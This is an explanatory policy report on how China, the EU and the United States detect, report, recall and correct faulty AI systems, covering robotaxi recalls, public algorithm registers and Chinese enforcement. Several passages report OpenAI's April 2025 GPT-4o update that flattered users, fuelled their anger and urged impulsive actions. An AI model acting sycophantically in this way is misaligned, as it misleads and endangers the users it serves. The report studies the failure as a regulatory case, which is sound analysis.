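# How China, the EU and the United States handle incidents and recalls of faulty AI systems

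## What counts as an incident, and what counts as a recall, when the product is an AI system?

Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to drive taxis, answer questions, sort job applicants and read medical scans. Some of these systems fail in ways that injure people, damage property or break the law. Depending on the country and the sector, authorities in China, the European Union and the United States can register a system, license its use, demand a report after an accident, or order a company to change the system or switch it off. Many of these powers grew out of laws on ordinary products, which a maker can repair or take back one at a time. Those laws are hard to apply to software that learned its behaviour from data, starting with what the words "incident" and "recall" mean.

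On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to the US company Zoox collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles while it looked for the cause. It later described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle defects and recalls. Above 40 miles per hour, the software could overestimate the likelihood that a car creeping out of a driveway would pull into the robotaxi's lane. If the car stopped instead, the robotaxi could not react in time because it had planned its path around the predicted movement.

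By 10 April Zoox had established in simulation that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, and it restarted service in slower areas. It confirmed the root cause on 11 April and reported the crash to NHTSA on 13 April. On 16 and 17 April it updated the software on all its vehicles on public roads and resumed full service. The recall came on 1 May, two weeks after the repair. Zoox owned all 270 recalled vehicles, so it had no other owners to notify.

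### Harm, near misses and the meaning of "recall"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has drafted definitions meant for use across borders. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as one or more events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition covers misuse and psychological harm. It also covers a collision that damages a car but hurts nobody.

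An AI hazard, in the same scheme, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, between late August and early December 2025, Zoox found 62 occasions on which its vehicles had needlessly crossed a lane line near an intersection, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) records that Zoox recalled the software even though no collision had occurred, so a US recall does not require an incident.

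*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts a near miss as a kind of incident and uses "hazard" only for a flaw in the system itself. Under that definition, a duty to report "incidents" covers the 62 lane crossings, but under the OECD's it does not. Keeping near misses separate makes it easier to see whether a law covers them.

Laws also set different thresholds for reporting. The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, creates a duty to report "serious incidents". In the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online guide to the Act, the term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and any infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The OECD's definition of a serious incident includes only serious violations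 of rights. A recruitment tool that unlawfully screened out a few applicants might therefore be a serious incident under the Act but an ordinary one under the OECD's definition. China's August 2023 rules on generative AI use a different trigger. Wei and Heim note that providers must report "illegal content" to the government, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

Containment quickly limits harm before anyone knows the cause of a failure, as Zoox's pause on 8 April did. Corrective action is broader and includes any step that brings a faulty system into compliance, from a software update to removal from the market. Withdrawal and recall are specific legal forms of corrective action. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), which governs the safety of consumer products in general, provides the baseline definitions. Withdrawal means stopping a product in the supply chain from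 reaching the market, and recall means getting back a product that consumers already have. The regulation requires safety assessments to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant, but it still treats a recall as the return of a physical product. It also would not cover a robotaxi ride, because it excludes vehicles that a transport service operates for its passengers.

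The AI Act widens the definition of a recall to cover returning an AI system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that amendments in 2026 did not change this wording. On a plain reading, a software update that leaves the system running is a corrective action under the Act, not a recall. In the United States the same update is a recall, because the term covers the manufacturer's formal notice of a defect together with the repair it offers. EU and US counts of "AI recalls" therefore cover different things.

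### Six steps from failure to repair

Handling a failure takes six steps: detection, reporting, containment, investigation, correction and return to service. Companies do not always take them in that order (Zoox contained the problem five days before it reported the crash), but each has to happen. Each step requires some mix of information about the failure, legal authority to act on it and technical access to the system.

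A developer can collect a great deal of information about an AI system and still miss a fault if it doesn't measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

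Reporting gets the information to someone with authority, and it needs a legal duty or a channel that people trust. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. A legal duty fills some of these gaps, but only for the events and companies it covers. Reports from the public and the press can fill in some of the rest, but Wei and Heim point out that databases built on them often lack the details needed to learn from a failure. They also note that if a regulator wants candid reports to help an industry learn, fining the companies responsible may discourage reporting. They suggest running separate systems for learning and enforcement.

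Containing a fault requires authority and technical access, but not an explanation of the fault. Containment fails if it comes too late or its scope is wrong. Zoox reopened its slower areas a day before it had confirmed the root cause, relying on its simulation to show that speed determined whether the fault occurred. If the simulation had been wrong, Zoox would have put vehicles back on the road where the fault could still occur.

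Investigators need logs, the exact version of the software that failed, a way to reproduce the failure, and some independence. Zoox diagnosed its own software after both the Las Vegas crash and the lane crossings, although it discussed the lane crossings with NHTSA during the process. CSET argues for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modeled on the boards that investigate the root causes of transport accidents. The case is strong when the developer faces lawsuits or a halt to its business, because it then has reasons to settle on a narrow cause.

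Correction requires access to every copy in use. It can fall short by missing some copies, or by missing some causes.

Before a system returns to service, someone must judge whether the repair is good enough, ideally someone who has the evidence and can refuse. In Las Vegas, Zoox approved its update through its own safety process and resumed service. An official check may come much later. In November, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that the agency was asking whether a 2025 software recall by Waymo, another robotaxi company, had worked.

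### Who holds the copies

A car maker that recalls a brake hose has to find every car that has it. Recalling software can be anywhere from trivial to impossible, depending on who controls the copies.

A hosted service such as ChatGPT is relatively easy to recall because it runs on computers that the company controls, and users only send it messages. The sycophancy became plain on the Sunday after the release. That same night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI can tell from its own traffic which version is answering, but a regulator cannot check this from outside and has to rely on the company's word or demand access.

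A company-owned fleet comes close to this. Zoox told NHTSA that it "solely owns, operates, and directly controls" its vehicles, and it replaced their software within two days of clearing the update. The public evidence that every vehicle received the update is Zoox's own statement, but 270 vehicles held by one company are at least easy to inspect.

Software takes longer to fix when it runs inside products that customers own, because the buyers control part of the process. Tesla's recall of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, covered 2,031,220 vehicles, and owners began to receive notices in February 2024. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 of them, about 90%, by the first quarterly report that May. By January 2026, almost two years after the first notices, the figure was 2,007,492, or just under 99%, which left 23,728 vehicles without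 a recorded remedy.

This is a very good result for a vehicle recall. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress, gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. Some of Tesla's advantage may come from the age of its cars, since vehicles up to three years old reach about 87% even when the repair requires a visit to a dealer. Some owners of older cars sell them, move or never get the recall letter, and in one survey about 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not responding. NHTSA cannot require owners to get the repair, but other countries do put pressure on them. Australia temporarily banned the registration of cars with unrepaired Takata air bags, which could explode, and reached 99.9% completion. Even a 100% completion rate would show only that every car had received the remedy, not that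 the remedy had fixed the fault.

Some models can be downloaded by anyone, and whoever has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run it on their own machine. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, its users deliberately archived more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

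In legal terms, Microsoft withdrew the product but had no way to recall it. It could stop supplying the file, but it could not disable the copies already downloaded, and neither it nor any authority could count them. A corrected version would have reached only the people who chose to install it.

### Why a patch is not a new part

In the form it filed with NHTSA, Zoox entered "Not Applicable" for the part number, did not report a supplier, and gave the percentage of products with the defect as 100. A mechanical defect often comes from one bad batch, but all vehicles running the same software share its faults. The robotaxi that crashed had the same defect as the others and happened to meet a hesitating car at the wrong speed. A software update likewise affects every vehicle that receives it, whether it repairs a fault or introduces one.

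Finding what to repair is harder too. OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers. No single component had broken and could be replaced, so OpenAI restored the entire previous model.

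A company can return to an earlier version only if that version was sound. The software in Zoox's first recall had been on the road since August 2024, eight months before the crash, so the company had no recent version without the fault and had to write a fix.

A correction to a driving system can turn out to be partial, because nobody can test the system in every situation it will meet. A garage that fits a new brake hose can reasonably call the job finished, whereas a learned system is "corrected" only in the sense that the fault has not reappeared in the situations anyone has tried so far. Zoox's trouble with lane lines, for example, had several causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. An update on 7 November 2025 dealt with some of the events, and a second followed on 19 December. In the filing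 for the second, Zoox added that it would keep monitoring and updating the software, "as is the nature" of such development.

### Who can order a change

A state-coordinated deployment regime is a set of rules under which public authorities register, permit or supervise AI systems in use and can order companies to change or stop them. Coordination was light in the Las Vegas case, where NHTSA received a report on the fifth day and a recall notice after the repair, and Zoox made every decision in between. Where coordination is heavy, an authority knows about a system before the public does, sets conditions for its use and can halt it directly. The degree of coordination can also vary by product within a country. In the United States, medical device makers often need the regulator's clearance before they sell anything, while car makers certify their own vehicles.

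| Place | Authority | What it covers | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online algorithms and public AI services | Both: takes filings (*bei'an*), in which providers submit details of a system, and supervises running services |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Market access for vehicles | Mainly before |
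| China | State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Product recalls, including vehicles | After |
| EU | National market surveillance authorities | AI systems and other products on each country's market | Mainly after |
| EU | Notified bodies, outside assessors that national authorities designate | Conformity checks on some high-risk systems | Mainly before |
| EU | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Chiefly general-purpose models, which serve many tasks and products | Mainly after |
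| US | NHTSA | Vehicle defects and recalls | Mainly after |
| US | State regulators, such as California's | Driverless vehicles on the state's roads | Both |
| US | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including those that use AI | Both |

Often one body can stop a system and another oversees its repair. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the company filed two recalls with NHTSA within days.

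## What do public registers of algorithms show about systems that fail?

When an AI system fails, people outside the company that built it may need to find out who is responsible for it, which version was running and who else uses it. Governments have begun to keep public registers that could help. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first in 2020, and *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 69 active public repositories worldwide in 2024. A company must get onto some of these registers before it can launch a product. Government departments fill in others themselves, listing their own software, and nobody outside has to approve the entries.

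### China's algorithm register and its generative AI filing

China's register grew out of worries about online content. Rules that took effect in March 2022 apply to recommendation algorithms that can affect public opinion or "have social mobilization capabilities". *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that operators must file basic information and assess the algorithms' security themselves. A second set of rules added synthetic media and the firms that supply the technology behind it. The rules do not define what triggers the duty to file. In practice, it applies to every AI service open to the public in China, including services built abroad, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

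A company files its business licence, the identity papers of the person responsible for the algorithm, details of the product and its monthly active users, and the security self-assessment. The assessment template varies with the type of algorithm, so a firm that schedules deliveries answers different questions from one that ranks search results. The CAC publishes only the algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, its main purpose and a filing number. It releases these in batches, as Word documents that readers have to download and combine. Pi and colleagues did so and counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025.

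Generative AI has a second filing process. The provider of a large model also submits its data annotation rules, keyword blocking lists and test sets, and goes through rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office. A company that only uses a model already on file follows a simpler procedure, called registration, with the same office. Generative services also make up about two thirds of the entries in the older algorithm register, so adding the two counts would count many services twice.

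MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that 748 generative services had completed the filing and 435 applications had registered by the end of 2025. The newest official figures, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), are 1,245 filings and 955 registrations as of 31 October 2026. Providers therefore completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). Subsidies may explain some of the growth in registers like these, since several local governments tie them to a successful filing, and Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. The totals count completed filings, so they don't show how many of the services still run.

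Providers must report any change to the filed information within ten working days. If they shut down a recommendation service, they must cancel its filing within twenty working days. These rules probably don't capture much of what happens to a model. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded changed information for only one generative service, when more than 1,100 were already on file. Companies adjust such services far more often, so either most updates do not count as a change or providers are not reporting them. Adding devices that a service runs on did lead to a filing in one case. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple's generative AI service had completed a filing for tablets and laptops. DeepSeek, which had released several models by November 2025, had two entries in the algorithm register.

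Regulators check filings before a service launches, and a provider that skips the procedure risks a takedown or a fine. But Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions.

### The EU database after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act requires the European Commission to run a database of high-risk systems, most of which are for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and policing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out the procedure. A provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. A public authority that wants to use the system must also register that use. The provider enters the data and must keep it up to date, and the articles on registration describe no official review of an entry before it appears.

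The public fields include contact details, a trade name, the system's purpose, a short account of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and the instructions for use. A status field shows whether the system is on the market or in service, is no longer so, or has been recalled by the provider. This is more than China publishes, but a failure can still go unrecorded. The Act does not count a software update as a recall, so a provider that repaired a dangerous fault with one would leave the status at "in service". The status field also has no option for a pause of a few days, like the one Zoox imposed on its robotaxis.

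Several kinds of system are missing from the public view. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. AI that counts as high-risk because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, does not have to be registered here unless it also has one of the listed uses.

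The most disputed entries concern systems that have a listed high-risk use but that the provider considers harmless enough to exempt. The Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register these systems. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that kept the requirement but deleted two fields from the entries, the list of countries and the short summary of why the provider thinks the system is not high-risk. Readers can now see which legal exemption a provider relies on but not its reasoning. National authorities can still request the full assessment, which the provider must write before launch.

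Nobody will be able to judge the database by its contents for some time. The same amendments postponed the rules that decide which listed uses are high-risk to 2 December 2027. They do not name the section of the Act that contains the registration duty, so its start date is open to argument, but few systems would have to be registered before the classification rules apply. A system that was on the market before the high-risk rules apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly. Providers and users of older systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

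### Lists of what governments themselves use

The Dutch government's algorithm register, by contrast, is voluntary and searchable, and it uses one general template for every kind of algorithm. Das and colleagues summarise earlier studies of Dutch organisations, which found selective disclosure, limited access and immature register-keeping that varied widely between organisations. They also cite other research that found problems, such as wrongful benefit denials, that a register entry had not revealed.

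*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) found that two German registers lack detailed fields for risks or impacts and do not publish their deadlines, update duties or review steps. It concludes that the registers serve more to promote government innovation than to inform critics. Britain has required central government to register its algorithmic tools since February 2024 and had published about eighty full entries by 2025. However, no regulator reviews the entries, and departments face no penalty for leaving a tool out.

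In the United States, a 2020 executive order requires federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their unclassified uses of AI. Each agency answers a questionnaire about each use. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions and combines the results. The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies have to answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses that they themselves have classified as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

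Audits of the published lists have found substantial underreporting and inconsistent categories, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reviewed 20 inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

### The same system, a year later

A single release of the inventory cannot show whether an entry has improved or got worse, so Das and colleagues tried to follow individual systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. This was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers, the 2025 numbers had a different format from those of 2023, and agencies renamed their systems. The researchers first matched identical numbers and titles, then scored the remaining pairs for similarity and checked the likely matches by hand. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. About 800 entries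 from 2024 had no match, and agencies might have retired, renamed, merged or split any of them. Readers therefore often could not tell from the inventory whether a faulty system had been switched off.

Completeness improved on some questions. The share of blank answers about who developed a system fell from about a fifth to under 3%. But much of the change in completeness came from individual agencies filling in the form differently. In 2024, the Department of Justice left the question about personal data blank in every entry that had to answer it, and in 2025 it left none of them blank. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did nearly the reverse. Its 2024 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, which draws on patients' medical histories, listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. The 2025 entry left all of this blank, so a researcher who suspected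 the score of racial bias could no longer learn from it that the model used race or ethnicity.

The answers about risk are even less complete. Of the deployed high-impact uses in 2025, 102 (about 45%) had no answer to the question about potential impacts, and 94 of those belonged to the VA. Agencies reported established operator training for only 18% of high-impact uses. Because the study covers what agencies wrote and not what they did, a blank does not prove that a safeguard is missing, but outsiders cannot check whether it exists.

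An agency can also avoid the questions by reclassifying a use. Of 272 linked uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer high-impact in 2025. Sixteen of these moved to a category that requires a written justification. The other 28 moved to "not high-impact", which does not require one, and 18 of them had no explanation. The Justice Department used the same sentence, close to the official definition, for all 32 of its entries that required a justification. Some labels also conflict. PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. A prisoner who believed the score was wrong would find different governance information depending on which entry they read first.

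The table compares what a member of the public can learn from each system.

| | China's register and filing | EU database | US federal inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Company name and filing number | Provider's name and contact details, plus public authorities using the system | Agency, often with the bureau |
| Version | Not among the published items | A reference that makes the system traceable, not necessarily a version number | No lasting identifier, and each release replaces the last |
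| Known risks | In the self-assessment, which is not public | Instructions for use, and summaries of public authorities' impact assessments | Potential impacts, for deployed high-impact uses only |
| Record of incidents | Not among the published items | No field | Not among the questions that Das and colleagues describe |
| Status after suspension | Provider must cancel the filing within 20 working days of ending a recommendation service | "No longer on the market" or "recalled", with no option for a pause | "Retired" is one of the life-cycle stages, with no stage for a pause |

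### Looking up three failures

In 2020 a Chinese magazine article, drawing on the work of sociologists, described how delivery platforms used algorithms to set routes and delivery times in ways that exploited and endangered couriers. Sheehan attributes the legal protections that followed to the public outcry. China's algorithm register did not exist then. It now has a category for scheduling algorithms, and a courier with the same complaint could look up the platform's entry. The entry would give the company's name and a line about the algorithm's purpose. Any information about how the software weighs speed against riders' safety would be in the company's unpublished self-assessment, if the company recorded it at all.

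The US inventory covers only software that federal agencies use, so it does not include the Zoox collision in Las Vegas. The recall report explains what went wrong and is far more informative than any register entry described here. It gives the fault, the speed above which it occurred, the number of vehicles and the date of the repair. The company had to write the report after the failure and describe the failure in it, whereas register entries are mostly written before anything has gone wrong.

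OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, before the EU's high-risk rules applied. Those rules would not have required OpenAI to register the update anyway, because a general chatbot is not in itself a listed high-risk use. Once the rules apply, the maker of a hiring tool built on the same model would have to register that tool. But the database has no field for the name of the underlying model, so an authority could not simply search it for every registered tool that might have the same fault.

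China does better at linking applications to the models they rely on. Live applications must show users which filed or registered service they use, including the model's name and number. The US inventory provides some of this information. In 2025 agencies reported their use of common commercial tools in a separate file, and 37 of 45 listed Microsoft Copilot. If Copilot developed a serious fault, officials would know which agencies to warn, but not what each was using it for.

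### Contacts, legal hooks and intentions

Public registers of algorithms are worth having because they can help identify who is responsible for a system after it fails, much as a number plate lets the police find a car's owner after a crash. They can do this even if their entries contain little information about how well the systems work. But each entry has to stay linked to its system, and this is the weakest point of the US inventory.

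The legal consequences of a register entry matter more than the contact details it contains, at least for companies that are easy to find anyway. In China, some app stores require a filing number for new listings, so a service without one can lose access to customers. In the United States, the high-impact label carries duties, including stopping any use that does not comply. The EU's list of self-exempted systems could give inspectors a place to start looking for providers who have claimed the exemption too readily. However, the American and European consequences both depend on a label that the registering party chooses. The 44 American reclassifications suggest that changing the label can remove the duties, and the EU has made doubtful cases harder to identify from the database alone by deleting the summary of reasons.

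Critics object that registers record intentions rather than performance, and the evidence so far supports them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* similarly distinguishes stated adoption from revealed behaviour: inventories are better at showing which uses an agency formally acknowledges than which bodies routinely rely on language models. None of the registers discussed here is likely to reveal a fault before users, journalists or the developer notice it. Registers can still help identify the responsible party and the other users of a faulty system after somebody else has found the fault, so this weakness is not a reason for governments to give up on them.

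Some of the repairs are easy to make. Das and colleagues recommend identifiers that stay the same across releases, a record of every revision, a stated reason for each reclassification, and a guide that distinguishes questions that did not apply from those an agency left blank. Readers could then at least see that an answer had disappeared and ask why. A lasting identifier would also let regulators attach later incident reports or suspension orders to a system's entry, so that anyone looking up the system would find its failures beside its stated purpose.

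## How does China correct or shut down online AI services?

When a chatbot or image generator in China produces something illegal, the company that runs it must deal with the problem first. The CAC steps in when the company fails to act or when officials find the problem themselves. Its national office writes the rules and plans enforcement campaigns, and its provincial offices do much of the inspecting.

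### What the provider must do

Article 14 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023) sets out the basic duty. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, by further training the model or similar means, and report to the authorities. If a user is using the service for illegal purposes, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the misuse to the authorities.

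The duty to correct the model is the most ambitious and the vaguest part of the article. It is ambitious because removing one bad answer does not stop the model from producing it again. An April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not generate the same content again. The final measures set no deadline and no test for a corrected model, and "similar means" could include a keyword filter that blocks the output without changing the model.

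A different weakness of reporting is that providers report to the same authorities that can punish them, an arrangement Wei and Heim warned may discourage candour. A company that finds illegal output before anyone else can quietly delete it, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or schedule work, according to the law-firm overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). An operator that finds illegal information must stop transmitting it, remove it, keep records and report it, but the rules do not add a duty to retrain the algorithm. The rules also forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's preferences or buying habits. Operators must let users turn off personalised recommendations, so users can avoid a faulty recommender without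 waiting for a repair.

### Stricter rules for AI companions

Since 15 July 2026, services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction have had their own rules. The CAC issued them jointly with four other bodies, including the police and industry ministries. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, shows that these rules come closer than the earlier ones to treating an AI service as a product that can malfunction.

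Article 10 makes the provider responsible for safety from launch to shutdown. The provider must monitor the service, find and correct systematic errors, handle safety incidents and keep logs. Article 13 requires the provider to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a serious financial loss. Under Article 24, a provider that discovers a major safety risk must restrict functions or stop the service, and keep the records.

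Article 22 requires the provider to assess the service's safety and send the result to the provincial CAC office; Article 24 does not itself require a report to the authorities. The provider must do this when it launches a service or adds related functions, when new technology changes the service significantly, when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when a safety risk could affect national security or the public interest. A major model update could therefore lead officials to review the service again, although the public register rarely records such updates.

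The rules also forbid pandering to users so heavily that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 had a similar fault. A companion app in China with that fault could break the law even if nothing it wrote was illegal in itself. A general assistant probably would not, because the rules exclude customer service, question answering, work tools and education unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

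董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services and Its Implementation"), find the central concepts and the position of the regulated companies unclear. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This distinction would matter when one company runs a companion app and another supplies the model, because the first may be able to stop the service but unable to correct the model. They also propose a risk assessment before release.

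Some companies acted without waiting for an order. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, a newsletter item from July 2026, reported on the two companies' moves around the time the rules took effect. A new rule can evidently lead companies to withdraw services even when no particular service has been found faulty.

### When a failure is a cybersecurity incident

A separate set of rules has governed the reporting of cybersecurity incidents since 1 November 2025. They apply to every company or public body that builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including providers of online AI services. According to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), a defect or failure in software or hardware counts as an incident, even without an attack, if it harms networks, information systems, or the data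 and applications in them, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy.

PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) gives deadlines of one to four hours for reporting more serious incidents. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour and central state bodies have two. Other companies, including most AI providers, have four hours to notify the provincial CAC office. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the operator must submit a final report on its causes, the damage, the response and the lessons.

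Companies must report incidents that fall in the third-highest of four grades, "relatively major", or above. That grade includes leaks of more than a million people's personal information and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. *网络安全事件分级指南*, a December 2023 draft of the grading scale, set the top grade's thresholds at 100 million people and 100 million yuan. It also placed a complete failure of critical infrastructure lasting six hours in the top grade. The draft counted outages at major government and news websites whether an attack or a fault had caused them.

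These rules could apply if a chatbot crashed for a day or leaked its users' conversations. They fit less well when the service runs normally but gives dangerous advice, because the harm is to the user rather than the network. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic model was never offline and damaged no data.

The State Council's *Regulations on Network Data Security Management* (网络数据安全管理条例) add a duty that applies before any harm occurs. A company that discovers a security defect in its product or service must fix it at once, tell users and report it. If the defect endangers national security or the public interest, the company must report it within 24 hours. This duty is closer to a product recall than anything in the generative AI measures, and it covers near misses. But it concerns security defects, so a model that is merely unreliable would probably fall outside it.

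### From a summons to prosecution

If a provider does not fix the problem itself, the authorities can choose from several measures. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe. In the table, "companion rules" means the rules on human-like services.

| Measure | Main legal basis | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Summons (*yuetan*), a formal talk with the head of the company | Cybersecurity Law; companion rules, Article 29 | It keeps running while the company removes the risk |
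| Ordered rectification | 2022 algorithm rules; 2023 measures, Article 21; companion rules, Article 30 | It keeps running, and the company has a deadline for the repair |
| Removal from app stores | Rules on mobile apps; companion rules, Article 25 | New users cannot download it, but installed copies may still work |
| Suspension | 2023 measures, Article 21; companion rules, Article 30 | It stops if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious |
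| Fine | Cybersecurity Law; 2022 algorithm rules; companion rules, Article 30 | None directly |
| Referral for prosecution | 2023 measures, Article 21, together with criminal law | Depends on the case |

The 2023 measures contain no fines of their own. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains that the drafters deleted the fines and the power to terminate a service, and preferred to guide companies to correct problems first. Authorities can still fine a provider under other laws. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious violations.

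Under the companion rules, the ordinary fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. Even the maximum is less than $30,000, which is small for a large company. Losing access to users costs far more, and Article 30 lets officials demand a halt to new registrations before they suspend the whole service. This keeps the problem from spreading to new users and lets existing users keep the service, but it doesn't protect them from the fault.

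The authorities can reach an uncooperative provider through app stores. Article 25 of the companion rules requires a store to check an app's safety assessment and filing. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. Because these are the store's own duties, the CAC does not need to find every app itself.

The public usually learns little about enforcement cases. On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced that CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, three apps from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had failed to label AI-generated content properly. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reported that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 measures and the labelling rules, and instructed local regulators to act. The account does not explain why the labels were missing, which a US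 recall notice would have had to do.

### The 2026 campaign

Two days after that announcement, on 30 April, the CAC started a national campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. Its targets included disinformation, harm to children and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content. Officials would also check large models for registration, safety review and the security of their training data, according to gov.cn, the central government's website. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties, suspension, a deadline for fixing violations and, in serious cases, referral to the police, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*.

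The first phase focused on the services themselves, targeting models without the required filing, weak safety filters, missing labels and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in training data to manipulate a model. The CAC published the results on 6 July, and 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reproduces them in full. Authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products and removed over 6 million items of content. They also acted against more than 26,000 accounts, took down over 1,300 AI goods offered for sale and removed nine open-source datasets.

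The CAC's announcement named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu (better known abroad as MiniMax) and DeepSeek as examples of platforms that had tightened their controls. It did not say whether officials had ordered the changes. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an online policy tracker, headlined its entry as the results of an investigation "involving" the five companies, but the CAC did not accuse any of them of a violation.

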